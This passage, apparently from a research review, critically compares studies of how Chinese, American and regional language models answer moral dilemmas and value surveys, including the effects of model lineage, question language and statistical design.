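The low consistency of the Chinese models is about what you would expect from their error rates. If ChatGLM made mistakes at the same rate with both wordings, but independently, it would be consistent on about 62% of the words (0.74² + 0.26²). It was actually consistent on 58%. For GPT-3.5, the expected figure is 87% and the actual figure is 84%.

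The Chinese models were therefore worse at recognising Chinese words for wrongdoing, which is not what we would expect if they had absorbed more Chinese culture. They were probably just weaker models. ChatGLM has only 6 billion parameters, and when it answered each scenario three times, it changed its choice at least once in 44% of them. A model that is partly guessing will look hesitant and agree less often with the students.

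Ernie doesn't fit this explanation as well. Its choices were more stable than those of either American model, so it wasn't guessing. But it gave its certainty as 2 out of 3 in 97% of its answers, which could be a habit of picking the middle of the scale. Adding a small American model, such as Llama 2 7B, would have helped separate capability from culture. If that model had hedged as much as ChatGLM, there would be little reason to explain the hedging by Chinese philosophy.

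### Six models and five ethical frameworks

*The Morality of Probability* also uses culture to explain its results, but it tests newer models on a different task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 18 dilemmas, each in versions of about 20, 80 and 320 words. Each dilemma has five possible outcomes, one for each of five ethical frameworks: utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics, and a form of libertarianism that puts private property and freedom from interference first. Six models ranked the outcomes and scored how moral each was from 0 to 100, and the researchers repeated this ten times.

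The paper's per-model table omits GPT-4.1, but that model's scores can be calculated from the averages for all six models. The calculated scores agree with the overall mean and range that the paper reports separately for GPT-4.1.

| Model | Care | Virtue | Utilitarian | Deontological | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.1 | 87.6 | 87.5 | 82.0 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4.1 (calculated) | 91.6 | 91.6 | 85.9 | 86.9 | 57.1 |
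| o3-mini | 88.9 | 87.5 | 79.6 | 79.9 | 60.3 |
| Phi-4 | 83.5 | 85.8 | 87.2 | 80.9 | 66.6 |
| **Average, American models** | 88.5 | 88.1 | 85.0 | 82.4 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.7 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 80.8 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.7 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 78.5 | 55.7 |
| **Average, Chinese models** | 88.7 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 79.7 | 60.2 |

The two DeepSeek models, R1 and V3, differ by 9 points in how they scored libertarian outcomes, while the Chinese and American averages differ by 1. R1 scored these outcomes low, but V3 scored them higher than three of the four American models did, and the American model GPT-4.1 scored them almost as low as R1 did. These results weaken the paper's explanation that R1's low scores likely come from Chinese training that discourages individualism.

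The national gap is larger than the gap between the two DeepSeek models only on deontological outcomes (2.7 points compared with 2.3). Without GPT-4.1, the American average on these outcomes is 1.2 points above the Chinese one instead of 2.7. The study could not have identified a national pattern even if the gaps had been larger, because it included only two Chinese models, both from the same company.

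Cultural background also doesn't easily explain what the six models have in common. The paper links care to Confucian thinking about relationships and libertarianism to the US constitution. Yet the American models score care about 27 points above libertarian outcomes, and the gap is almost the same for the Chinese models. If a preference for care shows Confucian influence, then GPT-4o shows as much of that influence as DeepSeek-V3. The paper acknowledges that its design cannot control for training data, censorship filters or fine-tuning, but its discussion still attributes small differences to training data and fine-tuning.

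The paper's comparison of reasoning and ordinary models has a more basic problem, because the text and the table disagree. In the text, the two reasoning models, o3-mini and R1, gave libertarian outcomes an average of 66.3, compared with 60.4 for the other models. The table reverses the order, with 58.0 for the reasoning models and 62.4 for the others. The reasoning models' figure for care also differs, at 91.4 in the text and 88.3 in the table.

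The text and the table also give different figures for the effect of length. In the text, scores fell by 6.2 points from the short to the long versions for reasoning models and by 2.1 for the others. In the table, R1's average fell by about 4 points and o3-mini's rose slightly, while the averages of GPT-4o and Phi-4, which are not reasoning models, fell by about 5. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that reasoning models respond more to context. There is better evidence that their rankings varied more between runs. The rankings from R1 and o3-mini were less stable than those from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, though Phi-4's were the least stable of all.

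The task also affected which framework came first. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o gave care the highest average score but more often ranked the utilitarian outcome first. In a separate task, the models wrote their own best answer to each dilemma and rated how well it fitted each framework. Utilitarianism scored highest with 77 points, followed by care with 72.5, while virtue fell to 60.5. To show that one country's models favour care, a study would need to find that preference in all three tasks.

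### Twenty models compared with people in both countries

Unlike the two studies above, *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared its models with people from both countries. It tested ten models from each. The American models are three versions of GPT, three of Claude, two of Gemini and two of Llama. The Chinese models come from seven companies and range from older ones, such as Baichuan2-13B and Yi-34B, to DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.

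The models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. Haslett and colleagues compared the answers with existing data from 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents to the questionnaire, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents to the survey. Each model answered every item 20 times in each of six conditions, which combined questions in Chinese or English with instructions that described the model as Chinese, described it as American or didn't mention nationality.

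People differ in how they use a rating scale, so Haslett and colleagues first standardised the ratings. They subtracted each respondent's own average and divided by the respondent's own standard deviation, and did the same for each model. They then calculated the cosine similarity between a model's ratings and a person's:

similarity = (m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + … + mₙpₙ) / n

Here m₁ is the model's standardised rating of the first item, p₁ is the person's, and n is the number of items. Because the ratings are standardised, the result is the same as an ordinary correlation. A value of 1 means that the two gave the same relative importance to every item, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means opposite priorities. If a model rates three statements 5, 3 and 1 and a person rates them 4, 3 and 2, their similarity is 1, because the measure compares priorities and does not measure how strongly they are held.

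In their main comparison, Haslett and colleagues did not assign the models a nationality. They compared the models' answers in Chinese with those of Chinese respondents, and their answers in English with those of Americans. Even so, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.18 higher than their similarity to Chinese people on the moral foundations questionnaire, and 0.30 higher on the World Values Survey.

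The developer's country made almost no difference. On the questionnaire, the researchers found no sign that the American lean was weaker in Chinese models (p > 0.7). On the World Values Survey, it was weaker by 0.03, or about a tenth (a gap of roughly 0.29 for Chinese models and 0.32 for American ones).

The tiny p-values make some of these small effects look more certain than they are. The questionnaire analysis includes more than 20,000 person-model pairs but only 20 models, and several of those are versions of the same product. An effect of 0.03 could easily change with a different set of ten Chinese models. The overall lean towards Americans is much better supported, because all 20 models share it.

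### How American the answers are

The human data complicate the questionnaire findings. When Haslett and colleagues averaged the Chinese respondents' ratings, the average was slightly more similar to the ratings of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese respondents.

This can happen when people in one country differ more from one another. A respondent with unusual priorities has a low similarity to any profile, whether a model's or a national average. If more Chinese respondents had unusual priorities, every model would look less Chinese on this measure. This probably explains some of the gap, but it cannot explain all of it, because each of the 20 models leaned substantially more towards Americans than the Chinese average did. Comparing each model with the two national averages, instead of with individuals, would reduce the problem.

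The World Values Survey doesn't have this complication. Its Chinese average was closer to Chinese individuals, as one would expect, so its gap of 0.30 is better evidence than the questionnaire's gap of 0.18.

Haslett and colleagues also removed parts of each test to see which ones produced the gap. On the questionnaire, removing the items about care closed about a third of it. American respondents and the models rated these items higher than any others, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. Removing the items on authority or loyalty widened the gap, so the models were relatively close to Chinese respondents on these two foundations, which people often associate with collectivism.

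On the World Values Survey, four questions contributed most to the gap, though none accounted for more than about a tenth of it. Chinese respondents considered homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans did, and considered corporal punishment and claiming government benefits without entitlement more justifiable. The models leaned towards the American view on all four. On homosexuality, the Chinese models were on average slightly more accepting than the American ones, the opposite of what one would expect if models simply reflected the values of the country where they were built.

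The paper's title refers to America, but its design cannot show that the values are specifically American. It includes only two countries, so a model that answered like a typical Swede would probably count as American too. Other research suggests a broader description. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 study by Tao and colleagues found that the major models' values resemble those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries in general.

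When the instructions gave no nationality, five models (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5) refused to answer some World Values Survey items, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 attempts. Haslett and colleagues left them out of the main survey analysis, which therefore covers seven American and eight Chinese models. The two countries differ on abortion, so the missing answers could matter. When the instructions gave a nationality, only three models had to be left out, and the analysis of individual questions showed the same pattern with this larger group.

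### Telling a model that it is Chinese

Assigning a nationality moved the answers in the expected direction. On the World Values Survey, similarity was 0.038 higher when the assigned nationality matched the respondent's. Matching the language had about the same effect, and matching the developer's country added only 0.008. All three effects were smaller on the questionnaire.

Haslett and colleagues describe the combined change as slight, but a rough calculation from their coefficients suggests that its size depends on the test. For a Chinese model that answers in Chinese as a Chinese citizen, the American lean would fall from 0.30 to about 0.20 on the World Values Survey and from 0.18 to about 0.14 on the questionnaire. This assumes that the average lean is the same with and without an assigned nationality. The reduction of about a third on the World Values Survey is not trivial, but the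 model would still be clearly closer to Americans.

Chinese models were not consistently better at taking on a Chinese identity. An assigned nationality had more effect on the questionnaire when it matched the developer's country, but less effect on the World Values Survey, where telling an American model that it was Chinese worked slightly better than telling a Chinese model the same thing. If Chinese models had a stronger grasp of Chinese values that their default answers did not show, the instruction should have helped them more on both tests.

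### Dilemmas and simulated respondents

Liu, Gu and colleagues use a different method and reach a similar conclusion about the developer's country. They combine several earlier studies, some from their own group, so the "20+" models they compare were not all given the same tests.

One of those studies, by Yuan and colleagues, used dilemmas between two right courses of action, such as telling the truth and being loyal. Chinese and Western models had similar preferences. Overall, the models chose truth over loyalty in 93% of cases, long-term over short-term interests in 84%, and the community over the individual in 72%. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that American models are individualist and Chinese ones collectivist. When the researchers changed the consequences to favour the option a model had rejected, the leading models from both groups, including Qwen2-72B, GPT-4o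 and Llama 3 70B, rarely switched.

Models from the same country also differed in how stable their priorities were over a series of worsening dilemmas. Claude and the Chinese model GLM-4-Air kept similar priorities throughout, while those of Llama and DeepSeek shifted. Liu, Gu and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than geography, but these models also differ in training data, size and post-training. The results are therefore evidence against a simple national explanation, but only weak evidence about the role of architecture. The paper also describes the test as having three stages in one place and five in another, and the number of stages affects how much a model's priorities can shift.

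Researchers also tested how well models can imitate people by having each model play many survey respondents from the United States and China. They compared the distribution of its answers with that of the real respondents using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Llama 3 models averaged 1.28 for American respondents and 1.35 for Chinese ones, while Mistral models averaged 0.93 and 0.92.

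These Western models therefore imitated Chinese and American respondents with about equal accuracy. This is consistent with the findings of Haslett and colleagues, who mainly measured how models answer when nobody tells them whom to represent. A model may hold enough information about Chinese opinion to imitate it and still give more American answers by default. The measures also differ, because Haslett and colleagues averaged 20 answers per item, while the divergence also increases when a model gives everyone the same moderate opinion but real people disagree.

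Liu, Gu and colleagues describe ChatGLM2-6B as balanced between American and Chinese values, but in Liu and colleagues' 2024 study it was one of the two models that represented Chinese collectivism. The model's parameters hadn't changed, so the difference must come from the tests.

In a further experiment, three models predicted individual Americans' answers to a social survey. When the models reasoned about each respondent's personality in several stages, the Chinese model Doubao was right 47% of the time, GPT-4o 38% and GLM-4-Air 34%. After correction for agreement expected by chance, GPT-4o and GLM-4-Air both scored 0.15 and Doubao scored 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect. All three did only slightly better than chance, and GPT-4o, the American model, had no clear advantage in predicting Americans' answers.

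### Reconciling the results

Part of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. In 2023, weak performance in Chinese could be mistaken for hesitation, but it is a poor explanation for the behavior of DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-235B. Improvements in the models can't explain the whole change, though, because Haslett and colleagues found that Baichuan2-13B and Yi-34B, Chinese models from the same period as ChatGLM2, also answered more like Americans. If older Chinese models had distinctively Chinese values, the two questionnaires didn't detect them.

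The choice of test probably matters more. A model can rank public order high in workplace dilemmas and still answer as Americans do about casual sex and corporal punishment. Broad questionnaires also average over many topics, so they can miss a large difference on one of them, such as surrogacy, where the Chinese models stood apart in Wu and colleagues' study. National influence may show up mainly on questions where China has a definite rule or an official position. That would fit the small differences on the questionnaires, since most of their items concern general priorities.

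The studies also use different human comparison groups. Liu and colleagues tested which models came closest to 30 Chinese students, while Haslett and colleagues tested which country's people each model most resembled. Both results can be true, since GPT-3.5 could resemble Chinese students more than ChatGLM does but resemble Americans even more.

Thirty students also can't represent a country of 1.4 billion people. Young, educated Chinese people may be closer to Americans on divorce or homosexuality than their grandparents are, so a model could agree with the students and still differ from the wider population. Researchers could check this by comparing each model separately with younger graduates and older respondents in the World Values Survey, which records age and education. In the imitation experiments, however, the models' answers on the Chinese data fitted women aged 30 to 49 best and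 people under 29 poorly, so "young and educated" may not describe the Chinese people whom models resemble.

### Which cultural explanations researchers tested

Haslett and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend on its developer's country, the nationality it is assigned and the language of the questions. They could measure the effects of assigned nationality and language directly by changing each within the same model. To study the effect of country, they had to compare different models, and Chinese and American models also differ in size, age and training. A small difference between the two groups could hide larger effects that cancel out. For example, training on Chinese text might make a model's answers more Chinese, while training on another model's outputs might make them more American.

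None of these studies tested the explanations that refer to Confucianism, moderation or American pluralism. To do so, researchers would need to know how much of the relevant text each model was trained on, or train two versions of a model with different amounts of it. *The Morality of Probability* infers the content of DeepSeek's training data from the company's location, then uses that content to explain DeepSeek's answers. The same reasoning could have explained almost any result. For example, if the Chinese models had preferred deontological outcomes, the paper could have cited Confucian duty.

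The explanations for the shared American lean are also untested, and Haslett and colleagues describe them as speculation. They suggest that about half of internet text is in English, that Chinese developers may have trained on the outputs of American models, and that training models to be harmless may raise their ratings on care. The last suggestion fits the questionnaire, where care items produced the largest part of the gap. It fits the World Values Survey less well, because training a model to avoid harm wouldn't obviously lead it to rate casual sex as more justifiable. Chinese regulators require models to reflect "core socialist values" but don't specify how models should answer survey questions on topics such as divorce, so a company could comply fully on politically sensitive topics and leave most of the answers in these surveys unchanged.

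## Models from other countries and models that share a base

Comparing only two countries can't show whether a developer's location matters in general. If it does, models from the Gulf, Russia and India should also differ from American ones. Researchers have tested such models on political figures, survey opinions and local knowledge, which gives only indirect evidence about how they respond to moral dilemmas. Many of their developers also started with an American, Chinese or French model and trained it further, so most of the training may have happened in another country.

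### Political figures in 19 models

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compares 19 models from eight countries. Nine come from outside China and the United States: GigaChat, YandexGPT and Vikhr from Russia, Mistral and Mixtral from France, Teuken from Germany, Jamba from Israel, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia.

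Buyl and colleagues asked each model, in up to six languages, to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, using prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". They didn't ask for opinions directly because models' answers to direct questions change with the wording. In a new conversation, they gave each description back to the same model and asked it to rate the writer's likely attitude to the person, from very negative to very positive. They labelled the people with 61 tags, such as equality or nationalisation, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

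Western models gave relatively high ratings to people associated with equality, human rights and minority groups, and relatively low ones to people associated with nationalisation or Marxism. Russian models rated nationalisers and Marxists relatively highly. Jais and Silma differed most from the rest, and gave relatively low ratings to people associated with human rights, peace and equality. American models answering in English rated some people much more highly than Chinese models answering in Chinese did, and most of these people were Hong Kong opposition politicians or Chinese human rights activists.

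These differences are clearer than those in Haslett and colleagues' twenty-model comparison, perhaps because China's government has a definite position on Hong Kong's opposition. Rating a politician is also different from judging what someone should do, so a model could describe a dissident unfavourably and still advise an employee to report fraud.

The regional averages also partly reflect language. Buyl and colleagues found that ratings shift with the language of the prompt, and each model answered only in the languages it supports. If one region's models answered mostly in Arabic and another's in all six languages, their averages could differ even if the models were otherwise identical. The models also rated their own descriptions, which adds uncertainty because two models could rate the same description differently. Having one model rate all the descriptions would remove that problem.

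Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people with progressive tags, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. The Arab group contains only Jais and Silma, so its distinctive profile could reflect two companies' choices rather than anything common to the region.

Buyl and colleagues suggest that the choice of training text and post-training methods both contribute, but they did not try to identify causes because most developers publish too little about their training. Some developers shape a model's values on purpose. According to *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V2 filtered out training text that reflected specifically American views, and the model then did worse on tests of alignment with Americans. Teuken's developers wanted it to reflect European values, and its French and Spanish answers were clear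 outliers at the progressive end. According to *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's colleagues, thinks the effects may be relatively small in isolation but substantial given how many people use the models.

### Moral questions, local knowledge and public opinion

Mistral's models have had more direct moral tests, in Ahmad and Takemoto's self-driving-car dilemmas and Hatemo and colleagues' trolley problems, but they don't form a recognisable French group. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), six models answered a moral questionnaire as people from different countries, and each model received a score for each country. For France, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.7 and its 123-billion-parameter model scored 0.4, with the four Llama and Qwen models between them. This suggests that the models'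 size or training probably mattered more than their developer's country.

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models' knowledge of Korea, Thailand and the Nordic countries, using questions from sources such as naturalisation tests and school exams. The Korean model HyperCLOVA X answered 72% of the Korean questions correctly, compared with 88% for GPT-4o, 57% for Mistral and 56% for Qwen2-72B. A model needs such knowledge to apply local norms, but it can have that knowledge without endorsing those norms in its answers.

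Several Gulf models have had similar tests. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) covers Jais, ALLaM, Fanar and Silma. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) included ALLaM, Fanar and Jais 2 among 26 models in a study of survey values in the Middle East and North Africa. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, October 2026) still described aligning Arabic models with the norms of particular countries as underexplored. None of these studies posed moral dilemmas. Neither Buyl and colleagues nor Zahraei and colleagues included a model from Japan, Korea, India or South-East Asia.

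*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six Indian and six global models with survey respondents. It first used ten World Values Survey questions, such as how important God is in one's life, to place models and countries on a map of values. With ordinary English prompts, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any of the Indian models were. The abstract states this without qualification, but under some other prompts one Indian model, Sarvam-M, was closer to India than the United States was.

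The second test used 94 questions on which Indians and Americans disagree, including whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. Agarwal and colleagues compared each model's distribution of answers with those of the two populations and calculated its lean on each question:

lean = (similarity to Indians − similarity to Americans) / (1 − similarity between Indians and Americans)

A lean of 1 is fully Indian and a lean of −1 is fully American. If a model's similarity is 0.6 to Indians and 0.7 to Americans, and the similarity between the two populations is 0.5, its lean is (0.6 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.5) = −0.2. Sarvam-M's average lean was about −0.22, and none of the models leaned significantly towards Indians.

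On one question, 30% of Indians and 4% of Americans said military rule would be a very good way to govern. Sarvam-M gave 98% of its probability to "very bad", which 17% of Indians and 63% of Americans chose. Its answers were closer to those of the American public but much more one-sided than those of either population.

### A 2024 test of BLOOM against two older surveys

An earlier study, *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024), looked for national differences within a single multilingual model. It tested BLOOMZ-560M, a 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, which the BigScience project trained on 46 human languages. The researchers lacked the computing power for the full model, which has 176 billion parameters. They compared BLOOMZ-560M with small versions of GPT-2, Meta's OPT and Alibaba's Qwen2.

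The models completed sentences such as "In China, getting a divorce is always justifiable". For each country and topic, the researchers subtracted the log probability of the disapproving ending from that of the approving one, then averaged the result over five pairs of endings. They compared these scores with two surveys, one from 2017 to 2020 covering 19 topics in 55 countries and the other from 2013 covering eight topics in 39.

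BLOOMZ's scores correlated with the larger survey at 0.25 and 0.29, depending on the sentence used, and with the smaller one at 0.16 and 0.11. Even the highest of these accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Qwen2's correlations ranged from 0.02 to −0.26. Papadopoulou and colleagues suggest that BLOOM did better because of its wider range of languages. This explanation is uncertain because BLOOMZ's correlation ranged from −0.36 to 0.36 depending on the endings and the sentence. The paper also gives two figures for the smallest OPT model on the same test, 0.17 and 0.33. If the higher figure is correct, this mainly English model did better than BLOOMZ.

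A positive correlation wouldn't necessarily show knowledge of different cultures. The researchers pooled countries and topics, so a model could score well by rating theft as worse than divorce everywhere. They also replaced missing survey answers with zero on a scale from 1 to 10, which makes a country with many missing answers look stricter. If 80% of people averaged 5 and the rest didn't answer, the country's score would be 4. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) later tested how well models group countries by their moral views. BLOOM scored −0.03 and 0.01 on the two surveys, where random grouping would be expected to score zero.

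### Regional models with foreign bases

A model's *lineage* is its descent from another model, through shared weights or through training on the other's outputs. Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, so many regional developers start from an existing one. NileChat, a model for Egyptian and Moroccan users, is built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. According to *NileChat* (2025), the developers continued that model's pretraining on about 99 billion words, which took 750 hours on four graphics processors. They mixed English, French, mathematics and code with the Egyptian and Moroccan text to preserve what the model had already learned.

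Some of NileChat's new text came from machine translation, which may bring in foreign moral associations. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes earlier work by Hämmerl and colleagues on models trained with matching sentences in several languages. This training removed the differences between languages in the models' moral scores and brought the scores close to those for English.

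A model can also be developed using several foreign models. The Arabic models in *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs* (2024) began as Llama 3, an American model from Meta. Their developers had another American model, OpenAI's GPT-4, produce 10,000 examples of rewritten text. They used these to train a small Qwen model from China, which then rewrote Arabic text containing 10 billion tokens. Finally, they trained the Llama models on the rewritten Arabic text.

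The table lists these models and others whose bases Agarwal, Chae and AlKhamissi and their colleagues identify.

| Regional model | Intended users | Base model | Base developer's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| NileChat | Egypt and Morocco | Qwen2.5-3B | China |
| LLaMA3-Tamed | Arabic speakers | Llama 3 | United States |
| AceGPT-13B-Chat | Arabic speakers | Llama 2 13B Chat | United States |
| Sarvam-M | India | Mistral 3.1 24B | France |
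| Airavata, Gajendra | India | Llama 2 7B | United States |
| Aryabhatta | India | Gemma 7B | United States |
| Typhoon-Llama3 | Thailand | Llama 3 | United States |
| Nordic-Llama3 | Nordic countries | Llama 3 | United States |

Lineage may also affect Buyl and colleagues' regional groups. They count Vikhr Nemo 12B as Russian, but its name and size match those of Mistral Nemo, a French model, so it was probably made by training that model further.

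### A regional model compared with its base

A regional model and its base usually share their architecture, size and most of their pretraining, so a reliable difference between them must come from training that they don't share. Models built separately in Egypt and the United States could differ in almost everything, so comparing a regional model with its base is a better way to study the effect of regional data.

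*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) tested AceGPT and its base, Llama 2, on 30 World Values Survey questions about social, political, ethical and other topics. Each model played 303 Egyptian and 303 American respondents, matched on age, sex, social class, education and marital status. The researchers compared the model's answers with the real respondents' answers, leaving out questions on which a matched Egyptian and American had agreed. The partial-credit score also gives credit for answers close to the respondent's on ordered scales.

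| Respondents | Scoring | Llama 2 | AceGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptians | Partial credit | 46.3% | 47.8% | +1.5 |
| Egyptians | Exact match | 24.5% | 29.7% | +5.2 |
| Americans | Partial credit | 63.1% | 52.8% | −10.3 |
| Americans | Exact match | 36.7% | 27.7% | −9.0 |

AceGPT's bias towards matching Americans' answers over Egyptians' is much smaller than Llama 2's, but mostly because AceGPT is worse at imitating Americans. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that all the models matched Americans better than Egyptians, although AceGPT matched Egyptians slightly better when only exact matches counted. With partial credit, AceGPT's gain over Llama 2 in matching Egyptians came entirely from questions in Arabic, where the score rose from 44.7% to 49.5%. In English it fell from 48.0% to 46.2%. AceGPT may understand Arabic questions better without having learned much about Egyptian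 values.

On the opinion questions, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B leaned towards American opinion, while the three Indian models built on them (Airavata, Gajendra and Aryabhatta) were close to neutral. Agarwal and colleagues regard neutrality as a failure in a model made for India, but these models had moved away from American opinion. The shift could also be a sign of damage, because a model that answers at random would look neutral too. On a separate test of cultural knowledge, Gajendra's accuracy fell from 57% to 45% on questions about India and from 69% to 59% on questions about the United States.

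Sarvam-M moved the other way, leaning further towards Americans than its base, Mistral 3.1, and sitting further from India on the map of values. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether each model's lean differed from zero, but not whether it differed from its base's, so some of these shifts could be noise.

None of these pairs clearly shows that regional training taught a model local moral views, and the surveys cover much more than morality. A stronger study would give moral dilemmas to the base model, the regional model and a third model made by training the same base on an equal amount of text unrelated to the region. If only the regional model's answers moved closer to those of local respondents, the content of the regional text would be the likely cause. If both retrained models' answers moved away from those of Americans, further training of any kind might explain the shift.

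### The effective number of models

Related models provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent models would give an equally precise average:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and r is the correlation between the results of models in the same family. With 20 models in five families of four and r = 0.7, the effective number is 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.7), or about 6.5. If the models in each family were identical (r = 1), the effective number would be five, one for each family.

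In this example, the margin of error is about 1.8 times as large as for 20 independent models (√3.1 ≈ 1.76). If each family belonged to only one country, a difference between countries with an apparent p-value of 0.01 would have a correct p-value of about 0.14.

The same calculation suggests that some large samples contain little independent evidence. The 29 proprietary models that Ahmad and Takemoto tested come from three companies. If each company counts as one family of about ten models, they are worth about four independent models when r is 0.7 and about eight when r is 0.3. The right value of r may depend on the question. For example, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are closely related but were at very different distances from the human answers. Researchers can estimate r by measuring how much of the variation between models lies between families rather than within them.

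Grouping models by country can also separate closely related models. If a study used Sarvam-M to represent India and Mistral 3.1 to represent France, the models' shared training would probably make the two countries look more alike.

Comparing a regional model with its base gives a more precise result than comparing two unrelated models, because the scores of a model and its base are correlated. With r = 0.7, the variance of the difference is 30% of the variance for two unrelated models. Ten regional models, each compared with a different base, would therefore provide about as much precision as 33 pairs of unrelated models.

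## The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

Asking one model the same question in two languages is a more controlled test than comparing a regional model with its base model, because the parameters stay the same and only the text changes. If the verdict changes, the developer's country cannot be the reason.

A study that tests Chinese models in Chinese and American models in English cannot separate the effect of language from that of the developer's country. Language may well have the larger effect. It mattered more than the developer's country in Haslett and colleagues' results from the World Values Survey, and QwQ-32B's moral-stage score was almost a point higher in Chinese than in English.

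### Trolley problems in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 460 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes, translated into 107 languages with Google Translate. Sixteen of the models are open-weight: seven versions of Llama, three of Gemma 2, three of Phi, two of Qwen 2, and Mistral 7B. The other three are OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

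For each language, the researchers recorded which group a model tended to spare on the six Moral Machine attributes that describe who is at risk, such as age and the number of lives. The standard deviation of these preferences across languages ranged from 14.7 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Google's Gemma 2 9B, apparently in percentage points. The two Chinese models, at 21.1 and 22.2, varied about as much as the Gemma models. OpenAI's three models averaged 16 and the open-weight models averaged 20. But both Llama 3 models, which are open-weight, were at about 15, so open weights don't make a model more sensitive to language.

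The languages did not group by culture either. In Llama 3.1 70B, English, Finnish and Chinese formed one cluster with similar preferences, and German, Italian and Ukrainian formed another. The model gave more weight to animals' lives in a third cluster, which included Georgian and Filipino.

Jin and colleagues also calculated each model's distance from human answers. They used Ahmad and Takemoto's formula, but with six attributes, and they replaced the AMCE with the share of dilemmas in which a group was spared. The distance can range from 0 to √6 (about 2.45). For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English, 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.59 in Catalan. For most models, the distance did not correlate significantly with a language's number of speakers, and the researchers conclude that less-spoken languages are not at a clear disadvantage.

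That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a model can score well on this measure by guessing. The researchers presented the two options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first would spare each group half the time. Calculated from Ahmad and Takemoto's rounded human values, its distance from the human answers would be about 0.5, which is smaller than Llama 3.1 70B's distance in English. A model that barely understands Luxembourgish could therefore seem well aligned in it. The number of speakers is also a poor guide to how much text a model has seen in a language, since a small population with good internet access can produce more online text than a large one without it.

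Some of the variation between languages probably comes from wording. Two Llama 3 models answered five paraphrases of each dilemma in 14 of the languages. In about a quarter of cases, fewer than four of the five answers agreed, although the language had not changed.

### Moral foundations in eight languages

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and MistralNeMo 12B, 100 times in each of eight languages. Language affected the scores for all six foundations, and its effect differed from model to model. Most differences between English and the other languages were not significant, although Spanish differed from English on proportionality, loyalty and authority.

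The study then compared four languages it associates with WEIRD populations (English, French, Spanish and Russian) with Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese. Llama and MistralNeMo gave lower average ratings in the second group on every foundation. Llama's average fell from 3.36 to 2.67 for loyalty and from 3.43 to 2.75 for authority. If Llama had absorbed the values of each language's speakers, these scores should have been higher in the second group, because people often associate loyalty and authority with collectivist societies. A simpler explanation is that the model gives lower ratings in those languages whatever the statement. Haslett and colleagues standardised their ratings to remove this kind of effect, but Aksoy compared the raw scores.

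GPT-4o mini's results are harder to explain by a change in how it used the scale. In the second group, it rated equality (3.08 against 2.59) and authority (3.81 against 3.59) higher but care lower (4.27 against 4.64), so its priorities also changed with the language.

Aksoy also compared the models with 100 human respondents in each of six languages. The two GPT models were closest to the respondents overall, although Llama was closest on care. The sample included only two open-weight models, both small, so the overall gap between them and the GPT models could again be due to size.

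### Crossing two languages

When a model reads a dilemma in Chinese, it usually reasons in Chinese as well. If its verdict differs from the one it gives in another language, the cause could be how it understood the story or how it reasoned about it. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated these two causes by also testing mismatched pairs, such as an English dilemma with Chinese reasoning.

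In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese.

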